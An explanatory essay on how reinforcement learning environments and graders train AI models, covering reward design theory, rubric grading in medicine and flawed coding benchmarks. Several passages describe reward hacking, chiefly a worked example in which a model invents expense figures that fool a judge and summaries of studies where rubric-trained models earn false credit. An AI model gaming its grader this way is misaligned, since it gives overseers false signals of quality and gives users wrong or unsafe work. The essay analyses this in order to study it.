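# Whether reinforcement learning environments can train all the behaviour that economically useful AI needs

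## The question and how reinforcement learning environments work

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts in a setting called an environment, a rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it tends to earn more reward next time. The environment can be a board game, a physics simulation, a copy of a company's software or a real warehouse. Reinforcement learning helped AI programs reach expert level at Go and StarCraft, and AI companies now use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and office work.

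In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, asked whether anyone could build an environment, simulated, real or mixed, that rewards the right behaviour on every task people want advanced AI to do. He left the question open. An industry has since grown up around building reinforcement learning environments, so there is now far more evidence than he had.

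### Hubinger's question

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven plans and judged each on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether we would like a system that pursued the objective its developers trained it on. Inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues that objective, rather than some other goal that happened to score well during training. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could fill the "economic niches" for advanced AI, meaning the kinds of work people would pay an AI system to do. Hubinger included these last two criteria, which concern usefulness, in a paper about safety because a safe system that nobody wants would leave the world exposed to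 whatever other developers build.

A plan called microscope AI may be competitive in training but not in performance. Developers train a model purely to predict data, study its internals, and pass what they find to human decision-makers. The training looks affordable, since models such as GPT-2 had shown that companies can train strong predictors, although Hubinger was unsure how much it would cost to extract what those predictors had learned. Performance is more doubtful because the plan produces no system that acts. In a podcast interview the same year, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he suggested that better-informed humans might be enough for the decisions a chief executive makes. A factory that needs very quick responses would probably need an AI in control.

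The question about environments arises under the plan he called "reinforcement learning + transparency tools". Developers would train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation with other agents and corrigibility (a willingness to accept human correction). The environment would imitate the evolutionary pressures that made humans cooperative, perhaps with an added reward for following human instructions. People would then inspect the trained model for signs of deception before anyone used it. This inspection addresses safety, but the agent's ability to do useful work depends on the environment.

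On performance, Hubinger allowed developers to combine simulation with real-world training, but insisted that the result must reward correct behaviour on the tasks they care about. His four test cases were good decision-making, good question-answering, good learning ability and fine motor control. He called these "highly non-trivial questions" and added that the answer depends on exactly which niches people want to fill. For example, another plan in his paper would confine an AI to science and engineering problems. Such a system would be useless for most jobs, but it might completely satisfy people who wanted advanced AI mainly for protein folding or curing disease.

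Learning ability differs from the other test cases because an agent that learned new work as quickly as a person could pick up most jobs after training, so nobody would need to build an environment for each. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has used this point to object to the environments companies now build to train models in web browsing and Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. But practice across many environments might itself produce a quick learner, and Hubinger was partly asking whether it can.

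### States, actions and rewards

Hubinger's example of an existing environment was the game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of simulated agents play in a walled area with movable boxes and ramps. The game has every part that reinforcement learning needs.

The state is the full description of the game at one moment, including the position and velocity of every object. An agent's observation includes only the part of the state in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone, plus readings from 30 range sensors around its body. Its actions are pushing itself in some direction, turning, grabbing an object, and locking an object in place. A physics engine computes the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. A hider's reward is +1 while no seeker can see any member of its team and −1 otherwise,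 with the signs reversed for seekers. Any agent that strays too far from the play area loses 10. One game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

The rule by which an agent chooses actions is its policy, here a neural network that takes observations and gives a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

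G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because both the policy and the game involve chance, the training algorithm aims at the expected return, the average of G over many episodes. It plays a batch of episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, and shifts the network's weights to make those actions more likely. Then it plays again with the new policy.

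The hide-and-seek game gave no reward for using boxes or ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb over the barricades with ramps, and 10 million later the hiders were locking the ramps away. So a designer can sometimes get a behaviour without rewarding it directly, provided it helps the agent achieve something that is rewarded. In this case, the agents needed more practice than any real-world setting could supply.

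Most of a designer's labour goes into the environment. *Position* (2024), a paper on robot learning, points out that a single general-purpose algorithm has succeeded at walking, object handling and drone racing, but that each success still took "immense manual task-specific modeling and engineering". The paper calls this work environment shaping, which means adjusting the reward and the other parts of the environment until training succeeds.

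### One training step on an expense report

A company that trains a language model to do office work uses the same parts in a different form. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, and they describe how these parts are usually arranged. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files or the state of a simulated application. A task adds a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that scores how far the model met it. Older usage counts the reward as part of the environment, and Hubinger's question only makes sense under that broader definition, because surroundings without a score give the model no reward.

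Barber and Denain's list of tasks includes filing an expense report. Suppose the prompt is to claim the costs of a three-day trip under the company's travel rules. The environment contains a folder of receipts, the rules, and a working imitation of the expense software. The model has tools to open a file, fill in a field and submit the form. After each tool call, it receives a text observation, such as the contents of a receipt. It cannot see the full state, which includes the software's database.

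A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from prompt to submission. The training software runs several rollouts, say eight, from the same starting point. They differ because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. In one rollout the model claims the hotel minibar, which the rules forbid, and in another it enters a Swiss receipt in euros. When a rollout ends, the grader compares the database with a correct record prepared by the task's author and gives a score of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

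Suppose two of the eight match. A common family of algorithms, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the best known, learns by comparing attempts at the same task. In its simplest form it subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The average here is 0.25, so each successful rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm then completes the step by changing the model's weights to make the words of the successful rollouts more probable and the words of the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight rollouts had failed or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

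The score applies to the whole rollout, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gains as much probability as the step that solved the problem. Useful steps stand out only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in successful ones. The algorithm also has no access to the author's intentions, so a rollout that produced the expected record by some trick, without reading any receipts, would also gain probability. Researchers call this reward hacking.

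### From multi-agent worlds to pretrained language models

Hubinger's plan assumed that the environment would form the agent's mind more or less from the beginning, a mainstream guess among safety researchers. He drew on *Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020), which described agents that compete for virtual food in a rich simulation and, in doing so, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. In this scenario, the simulated tasks need not resemble paid work, because a little further training would adapt the agents' general skills to real jobs. In January 2021, in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo still ranked multi-agent training among the most likely routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

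Developers instead first train a model to predict enormous quantities of human text, a stage called pretraining, and then apply reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Companies had already used reinforcement learning on language models, notably with human ratings of chatbot replies, but with less emphasis on tools and environments. Ngo partly anticipated this approach. He remarked in 2020 that GPT-3, a text predictor, came closer than any other system to his picture of long general training followed by brief adaptation. Hubinger had also acknowledged that an AI might acquire agency by imitating humans who already have it.

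OpenAI had tried something close to the environment-first approach. According to *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025), the company built a standard collection of game environments, then started two projects meant to turn the internet and the computer into games that an agent could learn to win. The work produced strong players of the video game Dota and a dexterous robot hand, but it never came close to producing an agent that could use a computer, and skill in one domain did not carry over to another. In Yao's view, the agents lacked the prior knowledge that pretraining on language later supplied.

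Yao's essay is an insider's recollection, written while he was a researcher at OpenAI. Computing power also grew over those years, so we can't tell from this history how much pretraining contributed on its own. But simple arithmetic supports him. If an untrained agent using the expense software had 50 possible actions at each of 20 steps, and only one sequence filed the report correctly, it would succeed by acting at random about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Every rollout would score zero, and the algorithm would have nothing to compare. A pretrained model can already read a receipt and has learned from many descriptions of expense policies, so some of its early attempts may well succeed. Training then has to make an existing ability reliable, which is much easier than creating it.

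Pretraining also made a new kind of action useful. A language model can write out its reasoning before it uses the software. This helps because the model has learned from similar reasoning in text and can apply it to situations it has never practised. Yao observes that in classical theory it should hurt, because it adds endless actions that change nothing in the outside world.

Pretraining on text helps with some tasks more than others. When Yao trained GPT-2 to play text-based games in 2019, it needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and did not transfer to new ones. He attributes this to the games being unlike ordinary internet text, and says language pretraining alone also gave a poor start in computer control and video games. Among Hubinger's test cases, question-answering gains most from human text and fine motor control probably gains least. However much a model knows beforehand,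 someone still has to decide what counts as good work and score it.

### What "incentivise" has to mean

An environment incentivises a behaviour when it gives that behaviour more reward than any alternative the agent could adopt. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and π* is a policy that does the job as people want it done, then J(π*) must exceed J(π) for every available policy that does the job differently or badly. For a real job, this requirement consists of several conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

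The reward has to reflect how well the model did the task. An expense report has a correct version, and a number can record whether the model produced it. It is much less clear how to score advice to a client who has not decided what they want. Even where a standard exists, the grader has to apply it correctly. A grader that checked only the total would give full marks to a report with the right total but every item in the wrong category.

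The setting must also be faithful to the place where the system will work, or the system may learn strategies that fail there. In hide-and-seek, the seekers discovered after 380 million episodes that they could stand on a box, grab it, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues had not expected this "box surfing", which was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The reward rightly favoured it as a sound strategy in the simulation, but it would achieve nothing in a real building.

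Even a perfect reward in a perfect replica determines only which policy is best, but training still has to find that policy, and an algorithm that improves by small steps can get stuck well short of it. Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* describes two hypotheses about how serious this problem is. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments lead training towards general intelligence. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most models stall with narrow, specialised skills unless the designer builds in particular features, which nobody has yet identified with confidence.

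The last condition is that skill from the trained tasks has to transfer to the untrained ones, since no one will build an environment for every job. Transfer can also make up for failures to meet the other conditions. If a model learns sound judgement on tasks with good graders and applies it to tasks that nobody can grade, the lack of graders for those tasks doesn't make it less useful. Human history is some reason for optimism about transfer because, as Ngo noted, evolution selected our ancestors for almost none of the work that people now do for pay. Results from the hide-and-seek agents are less encouraging. When Baker and colleagues moved them to a set of tests of memory, navigation and construction, the agents did better than untrained ones on several, but not by much.

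## Whether a reward can express every task

An expense report is easy to score because it has a correct version. Many jobs have several aims at once, call for caution, or come with instructions about what must remain possible, and it isn't obvious that a single number can capture all this. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Researchers have defined those words precisely in several ways, and the hypothesis holds under only some of the definitions.

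### "Reward is enough" and its critics

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is sufficient to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger needs perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and social skills to mislead thieves. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from understanding conversation, because what people say can help it predict messes. Since many different rewards would require the same abilities, the choice of reward might not matter much.

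Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in Go came at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded either. But Go has fixed rules and a perfect simulator, so success at it is far from general intelligence. The hypothesis also concerns agents that already maximise reward well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", which leaves open whether training can produce one. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed the claim as "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

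Even if the hypothesis is true, developers would still need a reward for each job. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and eventually builds a corporation to collect more. This agent might have all the abilities of a good manager, but it would manage someone else's company only if doing so helped it collect more pebbles.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They doubted that it could account for abilities that involve conflicting aims, such as sophisticated social behaviour. Animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and their priorities shift with circumstances. The paper argued that no single signal in the brain combines all these aims. They wanted AI systems to receive a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective.

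Their mathematical objection is to the usual way of combining objectives, adding them up with weights. Suppose a firm scores customer-service styles out of 10 for speed and for care. A hurried style gets 10 for speed and 0 for care, a painstaking one gets 0 and 10, and a balanced one gets 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced style the highest total, even if the firm's customers much prefer it.

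However, a grader doesn't have to add the two scores. If it uses the lower one as the reward, the balanced style gets 4 and the others get 0. The reward is still a single number, so the example is an argument against weighted sums rather than against scalar rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about changes in priorities. An agent that has only received the combined total has no basis for adapting when the firm decides that care matters more. With a language model, developers can reduce this problem by training it under many weightings, each stated in the prompt and applied by the grader, but this covers only the priorities that somebody thought to include.

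### Two states, two actions and no suitable reward

In the most common mathematical version of reinforcement learning, the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some simple tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In their smallest example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose different actions in the two states.

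Imagine a purchasing agent that places one order in the morning and one in the afternoon. The firm wants to use both of its suppliers, A and B, and doesn't care which comes first. The acceptable policies are therefore AB and BA, and the unacceptable ones are AA and BB. Let m be the reward for a morning order and n the reward for an afternoon order, with a subscript for the supplier. The four returns are:

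AB = m_A + n_B

BA = m_B + n_A

AA = m_A + n_A

BB = m_B + n_B

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two, because each pair contains all four rewards once. If AB and BA both earn the highest possible return V, then AA and BB together earn 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. The firm can't get even the weaker requirement that AB and BA both score higher than the others, because the two totals would then differ. Discounting makes no difference, because it shrinks all the afternoon rewards by the same factor.

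Adding one bit of memory to the state solves the problem. If the state in the afternoon includes which supplier received the morning order, the firm can give a reward of 1 for choosing the other supplier and 0 for choosing the same one. AB and BA then receive 1, while AA and BB receive 0.

Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

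A reward can always express a task when only one fixed policy is acceptable. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) construct such a reward by assigning 0 to the right action in each state and −1 to any other. They consider this too weak a test, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. A useful reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly, so that a slightly flawed expense report scores higher than a fraudulent one.

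### What a person's preferences must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

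- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

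When these hold, every history h has a utility u(h), and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A reward follows immediately. After each step, pay the agent the change in utility that the step caused:

reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added without discounting, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of an empty one. A developer can get the same result by rewarding the whole attempt only at the end, as the expense-report grader did.

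A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories can weaken a preference between them but can't reverse it. The purchasing task violates this condition because the firm prefers to order from B in the afternoon if it ordered from A in the morning, and from A if it ordered from B. A grader that reads the whole attempt doesn't need the fifth condition.

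Completeness is harder to get around. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals whose values are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, when an AI system advises on disciplinary cases, leniency to one employee may be unfair to the rest, and a manager may be unable to rank two recommendations yet not consider them equally good. Equal scores would misrepresent this, because a slight improvement to either recommendation would then make it the better choice, when the manager might still be unable to rank them. The same problem arises with the client who hasn't decided what they want, since improving the environment cannot supply a preference that nobody has. A firm could instead reward the system for setting out the choice clearly, though that is a different task, and perhaps a more useful one.

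### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examined three kinds of goal that matter in practice and found that Markov rewards can express almost none of them. Access to the full history helps with some of these goals more than others.

The first kind involves several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking matches a weighted sum of those objectives. This excludes ranking policies by their lowest score on any objective, or maximising one objective subject to a limit on another.

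A grader that reads everything may still be unable to enforce a limit on an average. Suppose a firm wants as many telephone sales as possible while complaints average no more than 2 per 100 calls. A pushy style makes 30 sales and causes 4 complaints per 100 calls, and a gentle style makes 10 sales and causes none. Choosing between them with equal probability on each call gives an average of 20 sales and 2 complaints per 100 calls. The firm ranks this mixture first, the gentle style second, and the pushy style last because it breaks the limit. But if a grader scores each call separately, the mixture's average score must be midway between the averages for the two styles, so it can't be higher than both.

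Fining the agent for each complaint doesn't help. The pushy style earns the most reward if the fine is worth less than five sales, the gentle style does if it is worth more, and all three styles tie at exactly five. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits like this can violate both independence and continuity, so a better memory won't solve the problem. The firm has to assess calls together, for instance by grading a whole day's work as one attempt. It could also use one of the specialised algorithms that Skalse and Abate cite, which keep the objectives separate during training.

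Random behaviour raises a similar problem. An auditor may want to pick claims for inspection at random, but no single pick is more random than another. Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only best policy. A practical remedy is to add opponents to the environment that learn to exploit any pattern.

A reward also can't exactly express a strict priority, such as putting safety before output, though this may not matter much. Suppose a warehouse ships at most 1,000 parcels in a shift, and its robot gets 1 point per parcel and loses 1,001 points for an injury. No number of parcels in a shift can then make up for an injury. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury lowers the robot's expected reward by only about 0.1 points, so the robot will take that chance to ship one more parcel. Most warehouses already accept small risks like this when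 they set their working speeds, even if their official policy puts safety first.

The second kind of goal involves caution about risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A company might well want this from an AI that manages its cash. Economists model such caution with a curve that flattens as it rises, so that each extra pound adds less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return of another. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories identically, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, the return from one equals the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

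A grader that sees the final balance can take its square root. The certain 5 then scores 2.24, and the gamble averages 1.66. Silver and colleagues claimed that a scalar reward can represent aversion to risk, and this is true under their definitions, which let the reward depend on the entire history. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the restriction can disappear when each state is reachable by only one path, but object that building the reward would then take detailed knowledge of the environment. That objection is weak here, because the grader needs to know only how much money is left.

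The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an AI that moves a company's database to a new system should always be able to restore the old one. The migration may look flawless in a transcript even if the only backup was unreadable halfway through. An ordinary reward can express this task in any one known environment, but someone has to identify every state from which recovery is possible, and the same reward may be wrong in other environments. In a simulation, the grader can copy the state at several points and try the restoration. On a live system, the company would need to run recovery drills, which take time and carry some risk.

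Skalse and Abate suggest that modal goals may be especially useful for agents that train in simulation and work in the real world. An agent that has learned to stay well away from unsafe states, rather than only to avoid entering them, has a margin for error if some danger is greater in the real world than in the simulation.

### Finding a reward that exists

The theorems leave few jobs that a reward cannot express, provided the grader can see the whole attempt and, where necessary, compare many attempts or test the environment itself. But proving that a reward exists is much easier than writing it down. A utility function for the imaginary expense software would assign a number to each of the roughly 10³⁴ possible sequences of actions. A developer has to replace that table of numbers with a short rule, which will probably be wrong about some attempts the developer did not foresee.

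Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a Markov reward whenever one exists, but its input includes a list of the acceptable policies. Skalse and Abate's method for a single policy also requires knowing the right action in every state. A developer who knew this much could train the agent to copy the right actions and would hardly need a reward. Vamplew and colleagues likewise argue that describing the squirrel's behaviour as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone construct a signal that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

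When a goal is vague, Silver and colleagues propose letting people supply the reward, since someone may recognise good work without being able to define it. This approach, and its extension to written rubrics and AI judges, replaces the problem of specifying a goal with the problem of judging results reliably.

Even a simple reward with two measurable parts involves judgement. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with a score for the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving information, both between 0 and 1. A perfect answer always beats a worthless one. But an answer that scores 0.6 with full retrieval progress gets 0.85 in total, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 with none. To help choose the weight, the researchers applied several candidates to thousands of saved attempts and counted how often each one ranked a worse answer above a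 better one.

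## How work is graded, and what happens when the grader is wrong

A grader can be a line of code that compares two numbers or a panel of doctors who read a whole consultation. Code is cheap to run and consistent, but it can check only what somebody defined in advance. Graders who use judgement can assess far more of the work people pay for, though they cost more and make more mistakes. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it exposes the weaknesses of both kinds of grader.

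### Graders that need little judgement

The simplest grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one. This suits mathematics and tasks that end in a single fact. Barber and Denain give the examples of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb and calculating companies' growth rates on a copy of a Bloomberg terminal. Such a grader doesn't check the method, so a lucky guess gets full marks. It can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2.

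Unit tests are small programs that run code and check its behaviour. They suit programming because the model can solve a problem in its own way. But they cover only the cases their author thought of, and they don't measure whether other engineers could maintain the code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests even though some are better designed than others.

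The database comparison from the expense-report example also works for bookings, orders and customer records, and it accepts any sequence of steps that produces the right record. It may fail correct work because of a harmless difference in a timestamp or a free-text note. It also misses anything outside the tables it covers, so a model that files the report correctly but also emails the receipts to a stranger would pass a check of the expense table.

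### Graders that rely on judgement

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that someone writes for each task, and a language model decides which of them an attempt meets. Rubrics suit medical advice, legal memos and research reports, which have no single correct version but have recognisable strengths and faults. The grade can be wrong if the model misapplies a criterion or the list leaves out something important.

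Developers can grade work without written criteria by using a learned preference model. They show people many pairs of outputs, record which output in each pair they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. These models can capture qualities that are hard to put into words, such as tone, but they tend to pick up superficial features like length and formatting. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty rubrics, cites a 2023 finding that training against a preference model eventually lowers the scores that outputs get from a more trusted one.

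Experts can assess a whole piece of work and notice faults that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI uses trained reviewers this way for GDPval, its test of professional tasks. But experts disagree with one another, and they are too slow to grade most of the answers a model writes during training. If a model writes 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions and an expert spends five minutes on each answer, grading them all once takes about 27,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person.

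The most direct way to grade work is by its real outcome, such as whether the patient recovered or the customer came back. This suits work with quick and frequent results, such as advertising. In other work, outcomes arrive late and depend heavily on luck, so a developer may need thousands of cases to tell good advice from bad. Outcomes can also mislead, since a salesperson who deceives customers may have high sales that month.

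### Training with rubrics in medicine

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question with a reference answer in front of it. The small model then wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric, and the GRPO algorithm updated the model. In one version of the method:

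reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9.

One question concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that lists the patient's test results, correctly calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it would be dangerous. But it would meet the criteria for using the formula and the patient's data, so it would score 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32. A safer answer that says only "give 150 over four hours" would meet one criterion and score 0.19.

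Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10. This at least lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on marks the judge gave without a rubric.

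A second experiment helps explain the gain. Training on scores from a judge with no reference answer or rubric gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric that a model wrote without seeing the reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A model-written rubric based on the reference answer gave 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. So a model can write the rubric, but it writes a better one when it has an expert's answer to work from.

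*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) extended the method to whole medical consultations. Its agent, based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, interviews a patient played by another language model and then submits a diagnosis, a treatment plan and clinical notes. In one of the 57,000 cases, a woman's blood pressure drug is making her lips swell. She mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the agent asks.

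A judge that can see the true diagnosis marks 26 aspects of the consultation, and the software combines them:

reward = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 each for history-taking, communication, documentation and style) − penalties

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The penalties for safety failures, formatting errors and overlong conversations can cancel the entire score. The simulation doesn't model what happens to the patient after treatment, so the score uses the judge's opinion of the plan in place of the outcome.

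Clinicians compared the trained agent with the original model on 97 cases without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of them. Their preference is stronger evidence than a higher rubric score because their verdicts were not used in the training reward. But the patients were simulated, and Liévin and colleagues accept that only a trial with real patients can establish clinical value.

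### Rejecting correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. The model reads a bug description, edits the code, and gets credit if the result passes hidden tests. Companies build many training tasks in the same way, so errors in the benchmark are a reasonable guide to errors in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description,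 so an equally good fix that uses another name fails.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, even though OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks. When it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

A faulty grader that rejects every attempt only wastes the task, but one that passes a few attempts for irrelevant reasons is worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered, from the software's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. Training on this task would reward a model for remembering one project's history and punish sound repairs by a model that didn't remember it.

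OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while teams of five engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The second audit found that some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The best pass rate had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks.

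### Accepting incorrect work

A grader that accepts bad work can do more damage in training than in a test, because training compounds small advantages. Suppose a model can handle expense reports in two ways. When it works honestly, it gets 70% of reports right, but the judge wrongly rejects one in seven of the correct ones, so only 60% pass. It can also invent plausible figures without opening a receipt. None of the resulting reports are correct, but the judge accepts 63% of them, so this shortcut passes 5% more often than honest work.

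The model initially takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts. After each round, the developers keep the attempts that passed and train the model to use the two approaches in the same proportions as those attempts. If p is the share of shortcuts, then:

new p = 0.63p ÷ (0.63p + 0.60(1 − p))

The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts therefore grows by a factor of 0.63 ÷ 0.60 = 1.05 each round. It starts at 1 to 99, is about even after 94 rounds, and reaches 99 to 1 after 188. Over those 188 rounds, the pass rate rises from 60% to 63%, which looks like modest progress, while the share of reports done correctly falls from 69% to less than 1%. With GRPO, the ratio would change at a different speed but, on average, in the same direction.

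The developers could stop this by keeping the judge from rejecting correct reports, even if it remained just as easy to fool. Honest work would then pass 70% of the time, and the ratio would shrink by a tenth each round until the shortcut almost disappeared. Wrongful rejections can therefore cause reward hacking too, because they can make the best available shortcut pass more often than the best honest work.

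Random errors are less dangerous than consistent ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to average out over many attempts. But if the judge is biased towards long answers, flattery or statements that the answer is correct, every answer with that feature gets an advantage, like the extra 5% in the example.

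Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this during training. They trained a version of the same small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three stronger models regraded the answers every 25 training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues then counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

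With the weaker judge, the share of apparent new successes that were false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a constant bias in either judge couldn't produce this pattern, because it would shift that judge's scores up or down without making one set of scores fall as the other rose.

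In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. For example, one criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both the calculation and a note that the safe dose is lower. A judge that accepted the calculation alone would raise the dangerous answer's score from 0.32 to 0.45.

These results also cast some doubt on *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini both to train its models and to mark the HealthBench answers. Part of the 31% gain may have come from the models learning to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The models also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which is harder to explain this way, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

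### Reward hacking outside controlled experiments

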